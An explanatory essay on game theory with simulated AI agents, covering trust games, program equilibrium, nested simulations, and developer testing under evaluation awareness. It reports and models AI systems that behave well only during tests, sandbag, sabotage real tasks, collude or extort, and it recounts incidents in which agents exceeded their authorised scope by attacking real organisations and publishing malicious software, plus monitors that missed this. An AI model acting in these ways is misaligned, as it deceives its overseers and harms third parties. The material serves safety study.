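Their main example is Alice, who can pay $7,000 to simulate Bobble's AI assistant before trusting it with her $100,000. If it is honest, she and Bobble split a $50,000 profit. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Assistant is honest | Assistant steals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice hires it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
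| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice simulated every time, Bobble would always send an honest assistant, and she would be paying $7,000 to learn what she already knew. She would do better to hire the assistant without simulating, but then Bobble would steal. The only stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing their own strategy while the other's stays the same. Here, both must choose at random, with probabilities that can be worked out from the table.

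1. Let *d* be the probability that the assistant steals. Hiring it blindly is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25 − 125*d* to Alice. Simulating is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 7 = 18 − 25*d*.
2. Alice will do sometimes one and sometimes the other only if they are worth the same, so 25 − 125*d* = 18 − 25*d*, which gives *d* = 7%.
3. Let *s* be the probability that Alice simulates, and suppose she otherwise hires blindly. Honesty earns Bobble 25 either way. Theft earns it 150, but only when she doesn't look, so it is worth 150(1 − *s*).
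4. These are equal when *s* = 5/6. Alice therefore hires blindly one time in six.

Alice expects to gain $25,000 − $125,000 × 0.07 = $16,250, and Bobble expects to gain $25,000. Without simulation, both would get nothing. Bobble's assistant succeeds in taking the money only about 1.2% of the time, when it is dishonest and Alice doesn't simulate it.

The option to simulate lets Alice and Bobble reach the better equilibrium but doesn't guarantee it, because the old outcome is still possible. If Bobble steals at least 72% of the time, simulating costs Alice more than it brings in, so she walks away without running the simulation. Bobble then earns nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change.

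Alice also has to know that the program she tested is the one that will handle her money. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other party could share fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. If a company can let Alice test an honest assistant and then use one that steals from her to manage her account, the test gives her no more reason to trust the company.

### Why cheaper simulation isn't used more often

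Suppose better tools cut the cost of a simulation from $7,000 to $1,000. This changes how often Bobble steals, but not how often Alice simulates. Her rate of 5/6 comes from step 3, which involves only Bobble's payoffs, and those haven't changed. If she simulated more often than that, Bobble would never steal, and then even $1,000 would be wasted.

| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | Assistant steals | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain |
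|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5/6 | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 5/6 | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 5/6 | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Above $20,000 | Never | At least 20% | $0 | $0 |

The first three rows show the better equilibrium. In each, Bobble steals just often enough to make the information worth its price. When Bobble steals 7% of the time, simulating Bobble for free would raise Alice's expected gain from $16,250 to $23,250, an increase of exactly the $7,000 she has to pay. Kovařík and colleagues prove that other games follow the same pattern. Except at a finite number of cost thresholds, a small change in the cost leaves the simulator's strategy the same and changes the other player's linearly.

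So Bobble needs the cost of simulating its assistant to be below $20,000, but gains nothing from lowering it further. All further savings go to Alice. She would simulate more often if Bobble had more to gain from theft. If theft brought Bobble $1.5 million and honesty still brought $25,000, she would have to simulate 98.3% of the time.

### Who gains and who loses

Alice and Bobble both benefit because the only obstacle to their deal is that she can't trust the assistant. Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result, subject to a technical condition about ties. If letting the AI's side publicly commit to an action in advance would make both players better off, then simulation that takes few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both than any without simulation.

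In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. Suppose you and an AI each pick a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the AI pays you $1, and otherwise you pay it $1. Without simulation, you lose an average of 80 cents a round. If you can simulate the AI for 10 cents, you do so every round and gain 90 cents each time. Haggling over a price is also zero-sum once both sides are sure to agree on something, so the manufacturer's rehearsals helped it at the supplier's expense.

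More surprisingly, the ability to simulate can hurt the simulator. The paper's example is abstract, but its payoffs fit a story about a manufacturer that can simulate a supplier's AI. The AI decides whether to make a standard or custom part, and the manufacturer decides how many to order. The manufacturer's payoff is listed first.

| | Standard part | Custom part |
|---|---|---|
| Large order | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
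| Small order | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The supplier wants a large order, but whatever the manufacturer does, it would rather make the standard part. Without simulation, it makes the standard part and the manufacturer places a small order, so the manufacturer gets 2 and the supplier gets 1. Free simulation adds another equilibrium. The manufacturer simulates the supplier before ordering, so the supplier can win a large order by making the custom part. The manufacturer then gets 1 and the supplier gets 2. The manufacturer would be better off if everyone knew that it couldn't simulate the supplier. It can't avoid this outcome by choosing not to simulate, because if it placed a large order without simulating, the supplier would switch back to the standard part and the manufacturer would get nothing.

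The same thing happens in Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who always simulates the AI in the other car will see that it will drive straight, and will swerve. If someone pays the driver to simulate, the only equilibrium left is the one the AI's owner likes best. So an owner who has built an AI that won't swerve may be glad to hand over its code.

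Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. In another of the paper's examples, you invite a partner to start a business that will earn each of you 100. Your partner will put their share in an account with a four-letter password. You could try to guess the password and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess sends you to jail, so you don't try. If you can easily simulate your partner choosing the password, you will know it. Your partner foresees this and turns you down, so neither of you earns the 100.

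In some games, both players do best when simulation takes some resources, but not too many. If the other player always simulated the AI, it would exploit the AI, and if it never did, the AI would exploit it. A quick test for whether simulation will help would be useful. When payoffs are drawn at random and simulation takes few resources, one can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every existing one, so probably no method is fast for every large game.

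### A simulator that learns only probabilities

A simulator that can't reproduce a language model's random draws learns only how often the model takes each action. In rock-paper-scissors, a simulator that can foresee the AI's move wins every round, but knowing only that the AI plays each move a third of the time gives it no advantage. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, by Kovařík, Sauerberg, Hammond and Conitzer, shows that being unable to predict the random draws can eliminate the benefits of simulation in the trust game.

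In their version, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, she and Bob each make $20,000. If it defects, she loses the $100,000 and Bob gains it. Simulation costs $2,000 and reveals only the probability *x* that the robot will cooperate. Alice's expected gain from lending, in thousands of dollars, is 20*x* − 100(1 − *x*) = 120*x* − 100, so she will lend if *x* is above 5/6, or 83.3%.

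Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He will be tempted to send one that cooperates 99% of the time instead, because Alice would still lend to it after seeing the simulation's result. He can go down to 85% for the same reason, and at that point her expected profit of $2,000 just covers the cost of the simulation. He will then go lower, because once Alice has run the simulation, she has spent the $2,000 whether or not she lends, so she will still lend at anything above 83.3%. An 83.3% robot earns Bob $33,300 on average when she lends, compared with $20,000 for one that always cooperates. But Alice can foresee that she would pay $2,000 to discover a robot that earns her nothing, so she doesn't simulate. Without simulation, the only equilibrium is for her to refuse the loan.

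Alice could avoid this if she could insist on a robot that never randomises. Any such robot would either cooperate or defect for certain, and the simulation would reveal which. Such a rule may be hard to enforce, since an AI could use the exact time at which a message arrives to randomise its choice.

She can also do better if she has a safer way to lend, such as secretly keeping the money in a country with higher taxes and more secure banks. With this partial trust, each side makes $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses only $25,000 to Bob if it defects. The robot can't tell whether it is getting partial or full trust. Partial trust is worth 35*x* − 25 thousand dollars to Alice, which is more than full trust when *x* is below 75/85, or 88.2%. Bob earns much more from full trust, so he has a reason not to set *x* below that level. At 88.2%, Alice makes about $5,900 before paying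 for the simulation.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates the robot 31% of the time, then lends in full or refuses depending on what she finds. The rest of the time, she trusts partially. On average, she gains about $3,400 and Bob gains about $17,200. Both gain less than they would from honest cooperation, but without simulation they would gain nothing.

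*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* proves that learning the AI's probabilities can't help both players in any game where the AI sees what the simulator has done before it acts. The proof assumes that the AI never picks a reply when another would be better for one player and no worse for the other. Such an AI can treat the simulator as badly as possible unless she does the one thing its owner wants. Even if she does it, the AI can leave her with no more than she could have guaranteed herself, so she gains nothing by paying for a simulation. Many dealings with AI agents fit this description, because people hand over money, access or information first and the agent acts afterwards.

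It is also NP-hard in general to decide whether this kind of simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, for either one, or in total. But the paper identifies some kinds of games where simulation helps, including games of partial trust and games in which the players must first agree on a project and then trust each other to carry it out. In some games, both players do better when the simulating player learns less. For example, your business partner could choose the password at random. If you could learn only the probabilities, the money would be safe and the partnership could go ahead.

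### Programs that read each other

In the examples so far, only one side could examine the other. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by open-source AI systems, so each can examine the other. Each fund has $10,000 left to give. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning up their own town at 3, and neither cares about the other's town. If both clean up their own town, each gets 30,000 units. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000. But whatever the other fund does, each gains 10,000 units by spending on its own town instead, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

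Donors might want the funds' software to be public, which would let each AI read the other's code before it decides. In the simplest model, each owner submits a program that receives the other program's code as input and returns an action. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither owner could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that all equilibria of the original game remain equilibria, because an owner can submit a program that ignores its input. So two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, but there are also new equilibria.

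The simplest approach uses a program that Levine calls CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both owners submit it, both programs cooperate. If one owner switched to a different program, the other's CliqueBot would defect. But a single extra space in one of the files is enough to make them defect, and two funds with different goals are unlikely to write the same program. FairBot avoids this problem by cooperating if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate.

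In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that uses simulation instead. It cooperates 1% of the time without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating, and every program earlier in the chain copies that cooperation. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If one owner submits Oesterheld's program, the other would get an average of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 by submitting a program that always defects, compared with 3 by submitting Oesterheld's program too.

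In these cases, the owners do the strategic thinking and the programs just follow instructions. An AI that thinks strategically for itself would also have to consider that it might be the copy its opponent is running.

### Simulations within simulations

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik and colleagues ask whether that thought could make such AIs cooperate. Two agents are about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Before they choose, a device that has both their programs runs a copy of the game and shows it to them. The agents care only about the outcome of the real game, even when they are copies.

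This doesn't work if the copies have no screen of their own. An agent that sees a screen then knows that it is real and that nobody will see its choice before the other agent chooses, so it defects. The screen may well show the copies cooperating, but the real agents can't learn anything about each other from that, because they know something the copies didn't.

Suppose instead that the copies also have a screen, which shows copies of them, who have a screen too, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, at each level the device stops with some small probability, say 1%, instead of running another simulation. The lowest pair of copies have no game to watch, so they choose first. The pair above them watch and then choose, and so on up to the real agents, who have watched every game below theirs.

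Say you are one of these agents and your screen has shown three nested games. You know there are three layers below you, but you don't know how many are above. If the device runs each further simulation with probability *p*, here 99%, then there is a 99% chance that at least one layer is above you, however many you have seen below. So the probability that you are real is 1 − *p*, or 1%. The probability that exactly *n* layers are above you is *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*).

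These probabilities avoid most of the controversy about self-locating uncertainty. The Sleeping Beauty problem is hard because one person may be in the same state of mind more than once. Here only one instance of you will ever choose after seeing exactly three nested games, and both answers to Sleeping Beauty that came up in Newcomb's problem give the same probabilities.

Now suppose that both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection on the screen, in which case they defect. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. You have seen only cooperation and are wondering whether to defect.

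- If you cooperate, so will everyone above you, and the real game pays 3.
- If you defect and are real, which has probability 1 − *p*, you get 5.
- If you defect and are a copy, which has probability *p*, the agents above you see it and defect, as does every pair above them. The real game pays 1.

Cooperating is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*,

or *p* ≥ 1/2. At 99%, defecting is worth only 1.04. The device therefore doesn't have to run very many simulations. With *p* = 1/2 it runs one nested game on average, and with *p* = 99% it runs 99.

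An agent that follows CDT can reason this way, because its choice may cause the real opponent to cooperate or defect. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this reasoning with cooperating because the other agent is similar to you, which depends on favouring one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

### Why this is a repeated game

The condition *p* ≥ 1/2 is the same as in an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where *p* is the probability of another round. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the conditions match because the two games correspond. The lowest simulation corresponds to the first round, the next one up to the second, and the real game to the last. In each round, the players know what has happened so far but not whether another round will follow.

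The simulation game gives players the same incentives as a repeated game, even though only its last round pays and every round of a repeated game does. Suppose *p* is 90%. Then the first game played is the real one with probability 10%, the second with probability 9%, the third with probability 8.1%, and so on. A player in an infinitely repeated game who values each round at 90% of the one before gives the rounds these same shares of the total weight. Each pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games, so the two games have the same equilibria.

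The simulation game has the same weaknesses. Suppose the device always runs exactly 100 nested games. An agent that has seen 100 games knows that it is real, and defects. An agent that has seen 99 knows that the real agent will defect, so it has no reason to cooperate, and the same reasoning applies to every copy below it. Kovarik and colleagues show that agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if they are uncertain how many nested games there are. Agents can cooperate even if they are free to refuse to be simulated, because they can treat a refusal as a defection.

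### Extortion between agents that simulate each other

Always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and so are many other patterns of play. By the folk theorem, if *p* is high enough, the players can achieve in equilibrium any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets more than the others could force on them, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kovarik and colleagues note that one agent can use this range of equilibria to extort the other.

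In their example, agent A demands that whenever the number of nested games is divisible by ten, B cooperates while A defects, and that otherwise both cooperate. If B ever refuses, A defects in every layer above. With *p* at 99%, the number is divisible by ten (counting zero) about 10.5% of the time, so A averages 3.21 and B averages 2.69. B would prefer the fair arrangement, which would give it 3, but refusing would leave it with about 1, so it gives in.

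A could demand much more. If B has to cooperate with a defector in a share *f* of cases, B averages 3(1 − *f*), which is above 1 if *f* is below two thirds. With *p* close enough to 1, A could raise its own average to almost 4.33 and leave B barely better off than under mutual defection. The theory doesn't determine which agent gets to make the demand. If each insists on being the extorter, they may both end up with 1.

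Unlike the threat to Dr. Evil, this threat works on an agent that cares only about the real world. B gives in because it is probably a copy, and a refusal by the copy would ruin the outcome for the real B.

Kovarik and colleagues expect participation to be voluntary, since each owner has to hand its decision to an agent that the device can run. An owner who foresaw extortion could stay out and accept the usual payoff of 1. This limits how much B can lose, but B could still get an unfair share of the gains.

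People outside the game may lose even when the agents treat each other fairly. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that we generally want firms to compete on price, and that AI pricing systems might collude instead. If two such systems could simulate each other, each would have an especially good way to check that the other wasn't about to undercut it.

### Language models that read each other's code

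Until recently, researchers mostly studied programs that people had written to make a theoretical point. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such programs and write their own. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict, without running the code, whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates.

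OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names. It was still right 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. This suggests that it followed the programs' logic and didn't just recognise famous strategies by name. Models did significantly worse on strategies that act partly at random. These models date from 2025, so today's would probably do better.

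The researchers then had copies of the open-weight model Kimi K2 play against each other by writing Python programs. In each of ten stages, each copy submitted a program to play ten rounds. From the second stage on, each copy saw its opponent's previous program before submitting its own. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and a third group to deceive when it helped.

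All three kinds of model did best against the cooperative models, which lost only a moderate amount to the others. The deceptive models made the most attempts at exploitation but didn't do much better than their opponents. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour. One deceptive model wrote a program for this game that tried each of its possible moves, simulated the opponent's reply, and picked the move with the best result. The simulation was crude because it assumed a simple greedy opponent instead of using a copy of the actual one.

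Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if the more successful kinds of model became more common over time. In the Coin Game, the models that pursued only their own payoff took over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive models could take over, depending on the starting mix. These results are some evidence that AI systems can reach cooperative equilibria by reading each other's code, but they don't show that transparency reliably leads to cooperation. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, reinforcement learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to converge on cooperation.

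Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma may also have come more from repeated play than from the players' ability to read each other's code. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, as the models switched to simple strategies that respond to the opponent's latest move. Those strategies also work when players can't read each other's code, and the models' training data probably described them.

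The programs were also much easier to inspect than the models that wrote them, because a player could read a short Python script but not the weights of the model that would write the next one. If a company let its model make each decision directly, its counterparts would have to run the model to predict its decisions, and the model might factor in the possibility that they were running it.

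## Tests in which the AI may be simulated by its developer

Before releasing a model, its developer runs copies of it on staged tasks, such as fixing invented software or breaking into a fictional company's network, and uses the results to predict what the model will do for customers. If the copies behave badly, the developer can retrain the model or hold it back. This makes the developer much like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, except that the reward is release rather than money.

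The forecast is reliable only if the model behaves the same way when its actions have real consequences. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. People planned that deception, but tests can also fail this way without a plan to deceive. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms that replicate and evolve inside a computer. The researchers wanted to avoid fast replicators, so they checked replication rates at certain times. The population evolved to replicate slowly during the checks and fast the rest of the time, although none of the organisms knew it was in an experiment.

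Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. A misaligned AI that always knew which tasks were tests could behave well in all of them and do as it liked afterwards, so the tests would show nothing about its goals.

### Hiding which task is real

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what a developer could achieve if the AI couldn't tell whether it was being tested. In their model, the AI either shares the developer's goals (aligned) or doesn't (misaligned). The developer gives it some number of tests that look exactly like the real task, and wipes its memory after each one. Depending on the results, the developer either gives it the real task or never uses it. The developer can't read the AI's goals or punish it.

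The AI understands this arrangement, but when it faces a task, it doesn't know how many came before or whether this one is real. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. The AI can only choose one probability of behaving well and apply it to every task, so it can't plan to behave during the tests and misbehave later.

Suppose a misaligned AI gets 9 points for sabotaging the real task, loses 1 point for doing it properly, and gets nothing if the developer never uses it. The developer uses it only if it behaves in all *n* tests. If it behaves with probability *p*, it passes them all with probability *p*ⁿ, and the real task is then worth 9(1 − *p*) − *p* points to it on average. It therefore chooses *p* to maximise

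*p*ⁿ × (9 − 10*p*),

which gives *p* = 0.9 × *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Tests | AI misbehaves on any given task | AI passes every test | AI passes, then sabotages the real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 14% |
| 5 | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 11% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

The tests help the developer in two ways. *Screening* means catching a misaligned AI before using it. *Disciplining* means getting a misaligned AI that passes them to behave better on the real task than it would if it knew the task was real. With ten tests, for example, it does the real task properly 82% of the time.

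More tests make the AI more cautious, because any given task is less likely to be the real one. Each test then reveals less, but Chen and colleagues prove that the AI's chance of passing them all still keeps falling as the developer adds tests. The AI will never behave more than 90% of the time, because at that rate it only breaks even on the real task (0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0), and above it the AI would rather not be used. With enough tests, it will therefore almost certainly fail at least one.

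An AI with more to gain from sabotage is harder to catch. If sabotage were worth 999 points, an AI facing 100 tests would misbehave on only about 1.1% of tasks and would pass all 100 tests a third of the time.

### Using an AI that might be misaligned

Whether the developer should aim for screening or disciplining depends on the stakes. Suppose the developer earns $1 million if the AI does the real task properly and loses $10 million if the AI sabotages it. Even a misaligned AI that behaved 90% of the time would lose the developer an average of $100,000 (0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $10 million), so the developer can only hope to screen such AIs out.

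If sabotage costs only $2 million, the same AI earns the developer an average of $700,000. The developer can then do better than screening if it runs many tests, sets the pass mark slightly below 90%, and promises to use any AI that passes. A misaligned AI will aim just above the pass mark, so it will almost always pass and will also behave nearly 90% of the time on the real task.

This works only if the developer is bound by its promise. Otherwise, it would be tempted after the tests to accept an AI that behaved 85% of the time, since that AI would still earn it an average of $550,000. A misaligned AI would foresee this and behave only two thirds of the time, at which point the developer expects to gain nothing by using it. The developer then does no better than if it could identify and discard misaligned AIs, although it needs only three tests to do that well. When it can't hope to do better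 than such screening, it doesn't need to make a promise.

A developer could also keep the AI unsure whether a task is a test, without wiping its memory, by choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose the developer draws a number from 0 to 99 and runs that many tests before the real task. The misaligned AI in the example does best by misbehaving at once, in case the first task is real, and the developer catches it 99% of the time. But one time in a hundred, the developer has to give the real task to an AI it has never tested. If the developer isn't bound to do so, it may well refuse. Chen and colleagues prove that, without this commitment, testing an AI that remembers its earlier tasks leaves the developer no better off than deciding on its initial suspicions alone.

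### What the tests have to be like

The results are better if the AI is less hostile. An AI that would rather do the real task properly than not be used at all will always behave well under suitable rules. The model also assumes that the AI sticks to the plan that looked best in advance. This assumption is compatible with CDT combined with one answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, and with EDT combined with the other. A developer that can choose how its AI reasons might pick a combination that makes the AI depart from that plan.

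Tests can screen an AI without being perfectly disguised as real use. Chen and colleagues show that an AI can receive hints about whether a task is real and still be almost certain to fail a test eventually, as long as anything it might observe in real use also appears in tests with some minimum probability. If real use contains something that tests never do, this guarantee no longer holds, and Kovařík and colleagues show that adding tests may then not improve the chance of catching the AI.

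The developer must also be able to recognise bad behaviour, and the AI's actions must matter only when the task is real. Tasks that meet all these conditions can be hard to find. For example, a proof of a famous conjecture is easy to check, but it would be just as valid if the AI found it during a test, so the AI's actions would matter even then. Long projects in business or research are harder to imitate and harder to assess. Chen and colleagues add that repeatedly running an AI with altered memories may be unethical if AI systems have interests of their own.

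### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

When Alice ran 100 copies of Bobble's assistant, she could treat its theft rate as fixed and estimate it from the results. Kovařík and colleagues argue that this method will fail for AIs that adjust their behaviour to the tests. Their example is a coding assistant that a company will test 1,000 times and then use 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would like to plant security vulnerabilities.

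Suppose a misaligned assistant plants a flaw in 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances. If the company sees 1,000 tests without a flaw, the odds that the assistant is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose that the assistant chooses how often to plant vulnerabilities, can't tell tests from use, and doesn't mind whether it behaves properly or goes unused. Its best rate is about one task in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it does, it plants about ten vulnerabilities over the 10,000 uses. After the same 1,000 clean tests, the company should still think there is a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

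With 2,000 tests, this assistant would halve the rate at which it plants vulnerabilities. It would still pass 37% of the time and plant about five vulnerabilities, so the extra tests wouldn't make it easier to catch. The AI in the table is easier to catch because it loses a point whenever it does the real task properly, which limits how far it will go to avoid detection. Extra tests only discipline the coding assistant, so it misbehaves less often. That may be acceptable for ordinary bugs, but not if a single vulnerability could do irreparable damage.

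Kovařík and colleagues warn against trusting such simple models too far. An assistant might do damage that the company can't distinguish from honest mistakes, and then no number of tests would deter it. They mainly want developers who cite test results as proof of safety to state their assumptions about the AI's strategy, so that others can check them.

Waiting for firmer evidence that AIs behave strategically may not help, because a strategic AI would undermine the tests that should supply it, and better tests may take years to develop. Developers could examine a model's internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues think this method may be harder to deceive, but expect an advanced AI could try.

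### Whether a superintelligence could be fooled

Some AI researchers propose making an AI permanently unsure whether it is in a simulation. A developer would train an AI in a small simulated world, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times. Even in the real world, the AI might then suspect that it was still in a simulation. If it saw a chance to take power from humans, it might hold back in case its real makers were watching.

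Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this plan in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). They have heard the plan from uncomfortably senior people at AI companies, and they don't think it would work, because a superintelligence would have many ways to recognise the real world and the developer would have to fake the evidence for all of them. Even if the AI had been in many artificial environments before, it could be very confident that it was no longer in one.

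The developer only has to leave the AI with enough doubt about whether it is in a simulation to make seizing power a bad bet. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that doubt to be tiny, and the resources that humans control to be very useful to the AI. They also see no particular reason for the AI to think that any simulators it imagined would reward kindness to humans. This second objection matters for arguments about simulation by a far more advanced civilisation.

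Kovařík and colleagues consider a broader version of this objection, that tests will stop working on superintelligent AI and so give developers a false sense of safety. They find the evidence far from conclusive. More capable AI will be better at spotting artificial situations, but it will also help developers create more realistic ones, and nobody knows which ability will improve faster.

The objection also seems weaker for less capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that is loose in the world and can examine it at length. An AI that only answers short requests is easier to fool, and its developer can restrict the real requests to ones that resemble the tests. So hidden tests may work for systems that come before superintelligence, even if the nested simulations would fail. The developer would still have to know when a system had become too capable to fool, and a misaligned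 system would have good reason to hide that it had.

### Models that suspect a test

Some models already notice when they are being tested. According to a note in If Anyone Builds It, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation.

Kovařík and colleagues reproduce part of an earlier test of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 model. The model had read that a high score on a set of biology questions would prevent its release, and it planned to get some wrong. It then reasoned that the real test might be whether it would give wrong answers on purpose, and it submitted the correct ones. Anyone who saw only the answers would have thought it had been honest throughout.

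Some models have mistaken real systems for a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Each model was supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's computers. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. According to Anthropic, the models took the real systems for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably", and this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

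In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident and revised this account. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let them continue, and that it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The new report has figures on how often two of the models described their situation as simulated, and on what happened when researchers changed the evidence.

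Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model described what it was seeing as part of the simulation after 72% of its actions, and as clearly real after 1%. When the researchers showed the same results, one at a time, to fresh instances of the model, they judged that 79% probably came from real systems, which suggests that the model could recognise a real system but mostly didn't over the course of a long task.

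To test whether the belief mattered, the researchers reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the software. With stronger evidence that the systems were real, the share of runs in which it said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with publishing in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. It abandoned that route only when told outright that the system was live and on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of runs.

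An internal research model responded more strongly to what it believed. It spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided that it was in a replica of the entire internet. In reruns of this stage, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. The researchers reran it from that point as well, and measured how often it backed off within ten turns:

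| Change to the rerun | Runs in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company made to look fictional | 0% |
| A statement that everything was simulated, inserted into its reasoning | 0% |
| A statement that the target was real, inserted into its reasoning | 100% |

By that point, the research model had already taken hundreds of actions toward breaking into outside systems, which may itself have made it more likely to continue. The researchers saw signs of a similar effect in Mythos 5. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

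### Mistaking a real situation for a test

Developers usually worry that an AI will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. The research model instead mistook a real situation for an artificial one, and it would have stopped much sooner if it had been sure that its target was real.

The other cases fit this description less well. Mythos 5 usually wrote that its surroundings were simulated, but its behaviour changed little when it changed its mind about this, unless the evidence was unmistakable. When asked for the probability that a target was real, one instance said 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. Anthropic also used tools meant to interpret a model's internal activity, and found weak signs that Mythos 5 was less sure than it claimed.

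Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was a legitimate target because its name matched that of the fictional company in the exercise. In reruns, the model was much less likely to proceed when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so its main error was believing it had permission. Models can also do this kind of damage without mistaking anything for a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks.

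Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, and only after saying that the environment was simulated. They were right, and these runs can't show how they would behave if they believed the environment was real.

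The possibility of a test can therefore make one AI behave better and another behave worse. The misaligned AI of Chen and colleagues cares only about real outcomes, so it behaves well in case it is being tested. But suppose an AI mainly wants to finish its assigned task and considers real harm 20 times as bad as failing. It should stop unless it is more than 95% sure that nothing around it is real. At the 5% chance of being in a real situation that Mythos 5 first gave, this AI would be indifferent between stopping and carrying on, and at 1% it would carry on. A developer that trains its models to treat any situation as a possible test could restrain the first AI and make the second more dangerous.

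The same mistake can mislead the people and programs that oversee a model. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

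## Offers and threats from a future civilisation that simulates AIs

A developer runs copies of an AI to find out how it will behave, but a copy can also be used to change what the original does. In Elga's thought experiment, the Philosophy Defense Force tries this by duplicating Dr. Evil and threatening to torture the duplicate if it doesn't comply. If Dr. Evil gives even odds to being the duplicate, as Elga recommends, refusing to comply carries a 50% risk of torture.

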